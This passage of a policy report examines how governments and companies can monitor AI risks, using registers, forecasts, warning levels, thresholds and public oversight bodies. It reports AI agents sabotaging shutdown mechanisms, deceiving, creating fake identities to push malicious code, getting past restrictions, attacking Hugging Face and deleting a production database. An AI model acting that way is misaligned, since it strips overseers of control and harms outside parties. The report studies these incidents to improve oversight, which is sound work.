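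This arrangement is defensible, since the guide recommends preparing for consequences that many risks share, and a hospital without power needs generators whatever caused the failure. But the response to a rogue AI system may have to differ, because the system might still be running and might react to attempts to stop it. A sudden attack by AI agents is also an acute event by the government's definition. The register came out two days before Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, so the next edition will be the first that can cover it.

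### The American assessment

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. Both agencies asked RAND for help. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with five other hazards. The table shows four of the six hazards.

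| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that causes global devastation | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcanic eruption | About once in 15,000 years | Clear signs of past eruptions, but an incomplete record |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect ones less so |
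| AI-enabled catastrophe | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues focused on how each catastrophe might unfold, what its effects would be, how people could intervene and how good the evidence was, rather than on its probability. For a hazard as new as AI, they would have had little confidence in an estimate from any source, including structured questioning of experts. They also thought a single number would hide the difference between a volcano, which has a geological record, and a technology with no comparable record. They warned readers not to mistake low confidence for low probability.

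The assessment counts four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in the economy or government, and reduced human capability, which includes people's control over their surroundings. A harm can therefore be catastrophic even if it kills few people, and Willis and colleagues list human disempowerment among the possible results of AI. Their framework covers a wider range of consequences than the British AI chapter does.

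The assessment by Willis and colleagues is weaker on preparation. For AI, they mark response and recovery as "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. That seems wrong, since officials can rehearse running a hospital or payment system without its usual software before they know what might disable it.

### Scenario exercises

Scenarios let an organisation test its plans without agreeing on probabilities. The Chronic Risks Analysis includes an exercise with five steps:

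1. Choose several chronic risks, perhaps at random, so that the group doesn't discuss only what it already fears.
2. Write short stories in which the risks combine, and keep the most challenging one.
3. Follow its consequences from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond.
4. Decide what to change now, how to adapt, what to take advantage of, what to continue and what to close down.
5. Pick the three most important measures and decide how to judge whether they work.

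Suppose a tax authority builds a scenario from AI, skills shortages and the dominance of technology companies. In the first year, the authority lets an AI system draft its decisions and stops hiring trainees. By the third year, few junior staff can decide a case unaided, and by the fifth, experienced staff are retiring. In the tenth year, the supplier doubles its price and the authority has nobody who could do the work instead. The scenario suggests several indicators: the number of trainees, the share of staff who can work unaided, and the time it would take to change supplier.

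Like the OECD's four futures for 2030, such scenarios don't come with probabilities, and readers tend to supply their own. Each development added to a scenario lowers its overall probability, as with the four steps to loss of control, even though the added detail makes it feel more plausible. Keeping the most challenging scenario is a good way to find weaknesses in a plan, but that scenario may be far from the most likely.

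### Asking a panel of experts

In structured forecasting, organisers ask many people the same precise question, collect their probabilities and reasons, and usually report the median. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 AI experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, so a monitor should publish the spread as well as the median.

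The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports survey answers from April and May on artificial general intelligence. Here the term meant a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

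It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts consider such a system as likely as not. Half of 80% is 40%, and on these figures the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.)

Other forecasters expect much faster progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines by 2030 that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, apparently including physical work. This target is harder than the panel's and the date is earlier, so the definitions can't explain the gap. The difference in respondents probably matters more, since people who follow AI forecasting closely may be unusually likely to expect rapid change.

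The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also moved its dates slightly earlier. The project's original model used METR's time horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, so that forecast depended heavily on how well the benchmark reflected real work. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

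### Forecasts of catastrophe and structural harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The panel made these estimates in May and June 2026 for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

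| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

On the British scale, the 2030 figures would score 1 if progress is slow and fall on the boundary between 2 and 3 if it is rapid. The institute says rapid progress multiplies the risk by about five, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the factor for 2030 is more than 12.

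The definition of harm can change the estimates even more. The same panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and its answers imply about 16% by 2031. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave *each* of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, defined as, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one such harm would be 85% or more, but if they always occurred together, it could be as low as 10%. The second survey also covers unemployment and the centralisation of power, which could cause large losses without any single event.

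To forecast structural harm, a panel needs a countable outcome. For example, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts expected people with up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2040, compared with 15% in 2023. That forecast could prove right even if AI had little to do with the low share.

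Scenarios can also distort forecasts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues that even the panel's slowest scenario described something close to AGI by 2030, which would leave a sceptic no suitable choice. The institute also asked what share of panelists would later choose each scenario, which is different from the scenario's probability. Someone could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 30% of panelists to call it rapid. After critics pointed out the confusion, the institute revised its report, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

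### Forecasts that progress overtook

In the spring survey, experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public expected 3. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR added an Anthropic model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts' with more than seven months to go. Extending the slowest of METR's three trends would have given 3.7 hours by December, which is higher than all three groups' forecasts.

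An earlier forecast was less accurate. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three in total.

Forecasters had made similar errors in the 2022 tournament that produced the estimates of 3% and 0.38% for extinction from AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts gave only an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%, that an AI system would reach gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it happened.

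This record is a good reason to take faster forecasts of AI capabilities seriously, but not to move every forecast to an earlier date. Participants in the tournament were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The 421 respondents in Epoch AI's analysis were almost exactly right in predicting a 40% score on a difficult mathematics benchmark, but they overestimated progress on a programming benchmark. They were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. They expected three AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did. Displacement and gradual disempowerment depend mostly on such effects, so forecasts of them should have wider margins of error than forecasts of test scores.

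### Choosing a method

| Method | When to use it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register | For sudden emergencies with past cases or good models | Slow harms, extreme outcomes and weak evidence behind a score |
| Description of pathways, as in the RAND assessment | For new hazards, to find where people could intervene | Which hazard deserves money first |
| Scenario exercise | To test plans and find indicators | How unlikely a detailed story is |
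| Expert forecast | For precise questions that will have a clear answer | Disagreement behind the median, and harms that are hard to count |

A monitor can combine registers, scenarios and forecasts. For loss of control, it could first describe the pathways, then enter a sudden version, such as an attack by escaped agents, in the register, and ask forecasters about steps along those pathways. For displacement, scenarios can suggest indicators, and a panel can forecast their values a year ahead, which is soon enough to learn from the errors.

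### Scoring a forecast afterwards

Scoring a forecast requires a rule, written beforehand, for deciding what happened. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

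For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The survey that Epoch AI analysed asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025.

| Risk | Median forecast | Did the rating rise? | Brier score |
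|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three related questions are far too few to judge a forecaster. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never scored because OpenAI dropped the category. A public body that relies on a company's ratings should name a substitute in advance in case the company drops them.

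Brier scores can be compared only when they cover the same questions, since easy questions produce low scores. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, on one leaderboard. With a larger set of forecasts, the monitor can also check calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they rated at 20% should happen. For numerical forecasts, the monitor can count how often the result fell within the stated range.

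Every forecasting score needs a simple baseline for comparison. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it still showed no advantage over extending the trend.

Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to be useful, and accuracy on short-run questions hasn't yet shown whose long-run forecasts to believe. Across the 38 tournament questions with known answers, the most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about long-run risks than the least accurate. The next group of questions will have answers in 2030.

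## Setting warning levels and allowing for false alarms

A warning level combines many observations into one number, so organisations can agree in advance what each will do when it rises. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues based theirs on indications and warning, the Cold War method for anticipating an attack. In that method, intelligence collectors watch for a list of indicators, and one or more indications trigger a planned response.

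Analysts know what mobilisation looks like because armies have done it many times, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had to build their list from theory, experiments and small failures.

### Seven indicators and a scale from 0 to 5

| Indicator | What the AI system does | A possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues unintended goals while appearing to comply | Missing or inconsistent records of its reasoning |
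| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight | Behaviour that varies with how easily a user gives way |
| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs | Different answers in tests and in real use |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | An altered shutdown script |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, data or permissions beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections |
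| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations | Success in training, but harmful methods in use |
| Drift | Behaves less and less as intended over time | Unlogged changes to the model |

The warning level depends mainly on where these behaviours appear and how often. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. By itself, this result is a Level 1 indication despite the high rate, because it happened in a laboratory.

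| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production (real use) |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; indications that are becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
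| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work and harm occurs on a large scale |

Ritika Verma, one of the report's authors, told the Institute for Security and Technology that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* also distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. The impossible cases need different preparation, because the only useful measures are those that limit in advance what an AI system could attack.

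In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to name a current level because they considered that outside the scope of their research. However, their own evidence ruled out the two lowest levels, because it included a coding assistant that deleted a database in production.

The criteria also have no time limit, so a single old experiment permanently rules out Level 0. The scale will soon stop being useful if it can only go up. A monitor could solve this by counting only indications from the past 12 months.

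### The summer of 2026 on the scale

Besides the breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing in July took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to win approval for it, but the project's maintainer refused.

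In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed all these incidents at Level 2, on the grounds that the models had reached production systems and every case pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. But the published criteria allow at least four answers.

| Level | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models were under evaluation, not in customers' hands | They entered real systems belonging to outsiders |
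| 2 | The effects reached production, but in few cases | Several indicators appeared together, which is a Level 3 criterion |
| 3 | Two developers' models behaved similarly, and OpenAI's got past an obstacle that earlier models had given up on | The cases shared unusual test conditions |
| 4 | The British case combined three indicators, agents concealed what they were doing, and Hugging Face lost data | Incidents were not widespread, and people stopped them |

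Much of the disagreement is about what "production" describes. If it describes the AI system, a model in an internal test isn't in production, and a careful reader could stop at Level 1. If it describes the computers the system acts on, Hugging Face's live database clearly counts. It is also unclear whether a case must meet all the Level 4 criteria or just one. The institute found unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation in the British case, so a reader who thinks one criterion is enough would reach Level 4.

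Level 3 fits the published wording best. It accounts for the indicators that appeared together, and Verma's reversibility test rules out Level 4. Later evidence strengthens this case. According to Eurasia Review, Anthropic reported on 9 October that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data, and that several such actions happened in regular use rather than in tests.

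The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the summer's events "significant loss of control events", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, while the Eurasia Review article places them low on the ladder. The two assessments could lead to different warning levels even if they rest on the same facts. To prevent this, a monitor should record separately where the AI system was running and where its actions took effect, and state whether each criterion is enough on its own.

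In October, NIST (the US standards institute), the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a definition that avoids the problem. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, they define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an attacker. The definition is voluntary and mainly covers training and evaluation, where these events began.

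Any level based on public reports is a minimum. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, cited by the US think tank CNAS (2026), pointed out that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than incidents they contain in their own systems.

### How often an alarm is right

A warning level sums up what people have observed, but it doesn't give the probability that harm is coming. To estimate that probability, analysts need to know how common precursors of the harm are, how often an indicator detects them, and how often it goes off when there is no precursor.

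Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor runs 10,000 monthly checks and 1% of them coincide with a real precursor. The indicator detects 90% of precursors but also goes off during 5% of the other checks. It therefore gives 90 correct alarms (90% of 100) and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900), so about 15% of its 585 alarms are correct.

The indicator is still useful, since an alarm raises the probability of a precursor from 1% to 15% and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.1%. But an official who heard that the indicator "catches 90% of precursors" could easily think an alarm meant a 90% chance of a precursor.

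If a second indicator has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, both go off in 81 of the 100 checks with a precursor and in about 25 of the checks without one. An alarm from both is right about 77% of the time, but requiring both means missing 19 precursors instead of 10. If the monitor accepts an alarm from either indicator, it misses only one precursor, but its alarms are right 9% of the time.

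The results depend heavily on how common precursors are.

| Checks with a real precursor | One indicator goes off | Two independent indicators go off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Right 2% of the time | Right 24% of the time |
| 1% | Right 15% of the time | Right 77% of the time |
| 10% | Right 67% of the time | Right 97% of the time |

Nobody knows which row applies to loss of control. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. Someone who believes him would start much nearer the bottom row than a sceptic would, so the two could reasonably disagree about what the same alarm meant.

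Monitors can at least estimate how often an indicator goes off when no harm follows. Some would go off often. For example, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure AI-written code as a sign of goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found security flaws in about 12% of AI-generated code. People write insecure code too, so insecure code from an AI is weak evidence that anyone is about to lose control of it.

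### Why AI indicators are seldom independent

The 77% figure assumes that a false alarm on one indicator doesn't make a false alarm on the other more likely. Suppose instead that when one gives a false alarm, the other also does 60% of the time. Both then give false alarms in 3% of the checks without a precursor, or 297 times. The joint alarm is right only about 21% of the time, so the second indicator adds very little.

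AI indicators often share a cause. The Institute for Security and Technology found three conditions common to all the summer's incidents: developers or testers had switched off some safety classifiers, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. Several similar incidents under those conditions are good evidence of what agents do when safeguards are off, but weaker evidence of what they do in ordinary use.

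Several incidents can also come to light for the same reason. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found the three breaches it announced in July. A count by disclosure date would show a cluster that month, partly because one discovery had prompted a search for others.

One action can also trigger several indicators. In the British case, the agent used fake identities to get code into a project it had no permission to change. The fake identities count as both deception and manipulation, and acting without permission is a third indicator, but all three describe a single attempt.

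*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that researchers haven't established which combination of behaviours would show that a system is close to escaping control, rather than failing in a particular test. It sorts 13 aspects of a system's behaviour under three factors. Grouping related signs is sensible because a monitor can then require evidence from different groups before issuing a warning. It would be even better to require different kinds of source, such as a laboratory test, a developer's logs and a victim's report, since one faulty test is unlikely to affect all three.

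### Choosing a threshold from the costs

An alarm that is right 15% of the time may still be worth acting on, depending on what the response costs and what it could prevent. A simple rule is to act when

chance that the alarm is right > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + loss a response would prevent).

Responding is worthwhile when the probability that a response is needed exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the cost of an unnecessary response divided by the sum of that cost and the net saving from a necessary one. The net saving is the loss society avoids by responding in time, minus the cost of the response. If an unnecessary response costs £5 million and a necessary one saves a net £95 million, the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 95) = 5%, so an alarm from one indicator is enough. If both figures are £50 million, the threshold is 50%, and it makes sense to wait for a second, independent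 indicator.

A monitor needs more than one threshold. A single indicator could be enough to justify measures that cause little disruption, such as asking a developer for its logs or checking more of an agent's actions. More disruptive measures, such as taking a widely used system offline, could require stronger evidence.

False alarms also make people less likely to respond to later alarms. If seven independent indicators each had a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would go off in about 30% of quiet months (1 − 0.95^7), or three to four months a year. If recipients stopped taking the alarms seriously and a response then saved only half as much, the threshold in the £5 million example would rise from 5% to almost 10%.

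The rule gives very low thresholds for catastrophes. If a £5 million measure would prevent a loss of £1 trillion, the threshold is 0.0005%, far below the 0.1% chance that remains when the indicator has not triggered an alarm, so the measure would be worth keeping in place all the time. This is a good argument for permanent safeguards that are cheap and likely to work, but a much weaker one for stopping AI development permanently, because that would cost far more than £5 million and the calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

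### A warning rule for job displacement

Labour statistics are regular enough for a precise rule. A statistical office should publish the rule's series and comparison group, and the size and duration needed for an alarm, before it sees the results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards to cause or avoid one. The sizes below are illustrative starting values.

| | Watch | Warning | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
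| Series | Employment of people aged 22–25 in the most exposed quarter of occupations, from payroll records | Same as for a watch | Total hours worked in the economy |
| Comparison group | People aged 35–49 in the same occupations | The same older workers, and people aged 22–25 in the less exposed half of occupations | Similar countries where fewer firms use AI |
| Size | 12-month growth at least 3 percentage points lower | At least 6 points lower than in each group | At least 3 points lower, while output grows |
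| Duration | Two quarters in a row | Four quarters in a row | Two quarters in a row |

Comparing young people in exposed jobs with their older colleagues removes most of the effect of a slump in the occupation, and comparing them with young people elsewhere does the same for a general hiring freeze. Suppose employment falls 4% among young people in exposed jobs but rises 3% among their older colleagues and 1% among young people elsewhere. The gaps are seven and five percentage points, which is enough for a watch but not for a warning.

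The rule also must not trigger a warning when employment is only returning to normal. A rule based only on yearly growth could have done so when young Americans in exposed jobs lost the employment gains they had made during the pandemic boom. The office can prevent this by also requiring employment in the exposed group, relative to each comparison group, to be below its 2015–2019 average.

Requiring growth to exceed the limit two quarters in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if the quarters were independent, because successive 12-month growth rates share nine months of data. If 10% of quarters exceed the limit by chance, the probability that two in a row do is much higher than 1%. The office should run the whole rule on data from before 2022 and count how often it triggers a warning, rather than multiply probabilities.

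A watch could prompt a quick survey of the employers concerned to find out whether they use AI and which tasks it has taken over. A warning would justify larger measures, such as more money for retraining, especially if the gap were widest at firms that had adopted AI. To stop the level from changing with every data release, the office could wait to lower it until the gap had stayed below 2 points for two quarters.

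### Thresholds at AI companies

Developers have their own thresholds, which link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for areas including cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promised not to deploy models that exceed them until its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

The wording of such a promise can matter as much as the test result. After GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the "high" cybersecurity level in February 2026, safety experts claimed that the company had left out required safeguards against misalignment. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had not shown this ability. The models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked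 alone for days, so the same defence would be much harder to make for them.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic crossed a major threshold later in the year, but they used very different evidence.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve |
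| What crossed it | One model, Astra | The company's expected progress |
| Evidence | Tests and other evidence about that model | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress |
| Date | 1 September | 10 November |

OpenAI tightened its safeguards before it was sure that Astra met the "critical" threshold. On 18 August it had only preliminary evidence that the model might do so, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. It also required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, and this monitoring uses roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.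 Some of that time and computing power would have been wasted if the alarm had been false, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed two weeks later that the model met the threshold.

Anthropic announced its decision in a filing for its stock-market listing. The day before, it had published a document in which it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future research. A threshold based on expected progress gives earlier warning, but outsiders can't check it by testing a model. Waiting for observed results is also risky. Anthropic admitted that it had not always noticed sharp accelerations immediately, according to *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement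 threshold* (UA.News).

Crossing a threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it once did. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints are listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the February 2026 third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos. Those decisions count in its favour, but a government can't plan around voluntary restraint as it could around a firm commitment.

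OpenAI is rewriting its framework too. A threshold that takes effect only at release comes too late for attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. In May 2026, OpenAI also published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers that include loss of control and harmful manipulation. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards for developers and argued for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes compared with people.

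## Who does the monitoring and who must act on a warning

Companies can change their own thresholds, so governments also need monitors that don't depend on a company's promises. The main public monitors differ most in whether they can demand access to a model and whether anyone has to respond to their warnings.

### What four public bodies can do

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and focuses on national security risks. The EU's AI Office, inside the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts. The UN General Assembly appoints the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first report in July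 2026.

| Body | What it may inspect | Is access voluntary? | What it publishes | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models and safeguards that developers share, and anything on public release | Yes | Trend reports and selected test results | Nobody |
| CAISI | Much the same | Yes | Selected evaluations and technical guidance | Nobody |
| EU AI Office and scientific panel | Companies' documents and models, including weights and source code | No | The panel's opinions, with confidential parts removed | The AI Office must evaluate the panel's alerts, but need not act on them |
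| UN panel | Existing research | It has no right of access | A yearly report and occasional statements | Nobody |

Voluntary access needs no legislation, and a company may talk more freely to testers who can't fine it. But a developer that dislikes a finding can refuse the next request, and one that keeps its best model in-house can choose not to tell testers that the model exists.

The British institute also answers to a department that wants AI to succeed commercially. In March 2026 the junior minister Narayan described its role as helping AI fulfil its potential for growth while working with companies to manage the risks. There is no sign that this has softened the institute's findings. Its leaders wrote bluntly to the prime minister in November, though no law obliges a prime minister to answer such a letter.

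Governments can act even when they have no duty to, as the US government did in June when it suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. That helps when ministers are already alarmed, but a monitor can't count on them to act.

The UN panel can't inspect a model or order anyone to act, and its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Its advantage is its audience, since almost every government belongs to the body that appointed the panel. It can also comment between its yearly reports, as it did about the Hugging Face attack within about two months.

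These bodies are less independent than they look, because Yoshua Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. The same warning from all three would not amount to three separate judgements.

### The EU's qualified alert, step by step

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the scientific panel to the AI Office. Article 90 of the AI Act provides for these alerts, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure.

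1. A member suspects that a general-purpose model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. Members can start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative.
2. If the panel needs a company's records, a third of its members can back a request for them. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and the Commission can then demand the records under Article 91.
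3. A majority of all members votes for the alert. With 60 members, that means 31.
4. The panel sends the AI Office the facts, its reasons and a contact at the company.
5. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to take action or close the alert. Before it acts, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Members who don't vote count against the alert. If 45 members vote and 30 are in favour, the alert fails even though two-thirds of voters supported it. The panel can reduce this effect through its own rules, for example by treating silence as consent.

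The AI Office can also restart the two-week limit by asking for more information at any time before it decides. The two weeks then run from the day it receives the answer, and the regulation doesn't limit how often it can ask.

The AI Office must give reasons if it refuses to obtain records for the panel. The regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert, which is the more important decision. A sensible amendment would require the office to give written reasons for closing an alert and to publish them once any security problem has been fixed.

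Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers in response to an alert. The recitals, which form the Act's preamble, suggest a firmer response. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". In EU law, however, the article prevails over the preamble.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce demands for information and fine companies that refuse. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators get the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own staff have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are testing. Otherwise, the company could learn the tests and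 train its next model to pass them.

If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the company to reduce that risk. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can make a company's promises binding. A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

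In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings, but only if it makes a prima facie finding that the company has infringed the Act. This makes it harder to quickly stop an alarming model from a company that has apparently followed the rules. Keeping a model off the market may also do little if its developer uses it only internally, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

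The panel has fairly strong protections for its independence. Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. But the AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, and members are paid only for certain tasks that the office requests, so an expert who prepares an alert on their own initiative apparently isn't paid for it.

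### Whether the panel has issued an alert

There was no public record of a qualified alert by early November 2026. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions no alert, though it describes a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and self-improving AI.

The panel may have issued an alert that hasn't been published. The 2025 regulation requires the secretariat to publish opinions, recommendations and the conclusions of hearings, but it doesn't mention alerts. Keeping an alert secret may be justified while the weakness it describes remains unrepaired. But if alerts stayed secret permanently, the public couldn't tell whether the panel had seen no danger or the AI Office had closed the panel's warnings.

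The panel also started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, during the year before its own enforcement powers began. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody could have issued an alert for the first ten of those 12 months.

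The lack of a known alert is more likely due to the requirement for a concrete risk from a particular model than to indifference at the top. *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (Cakirtekin, 2026) reports that in August the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU considered losing control of AI one of the most serious security risks. The requirement suits a model with a dangerous ability much better than a slow harm from thousands of employers using many models.

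### Warnings between countries

An AI agent can enter a network on another continent within minutes, and the victim's government may not know where it came from. In the Medicare case, Australia depended on an email from OpenAI. The risk is greater between rival states, because an accidental intrusion can look like an attack.

The United States and China have discussed an emergency channel since 2023. Talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to American participants, the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the discussion to US export controls. That November, the two countries still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks, but changed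 its mind in spring 2026 after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities.

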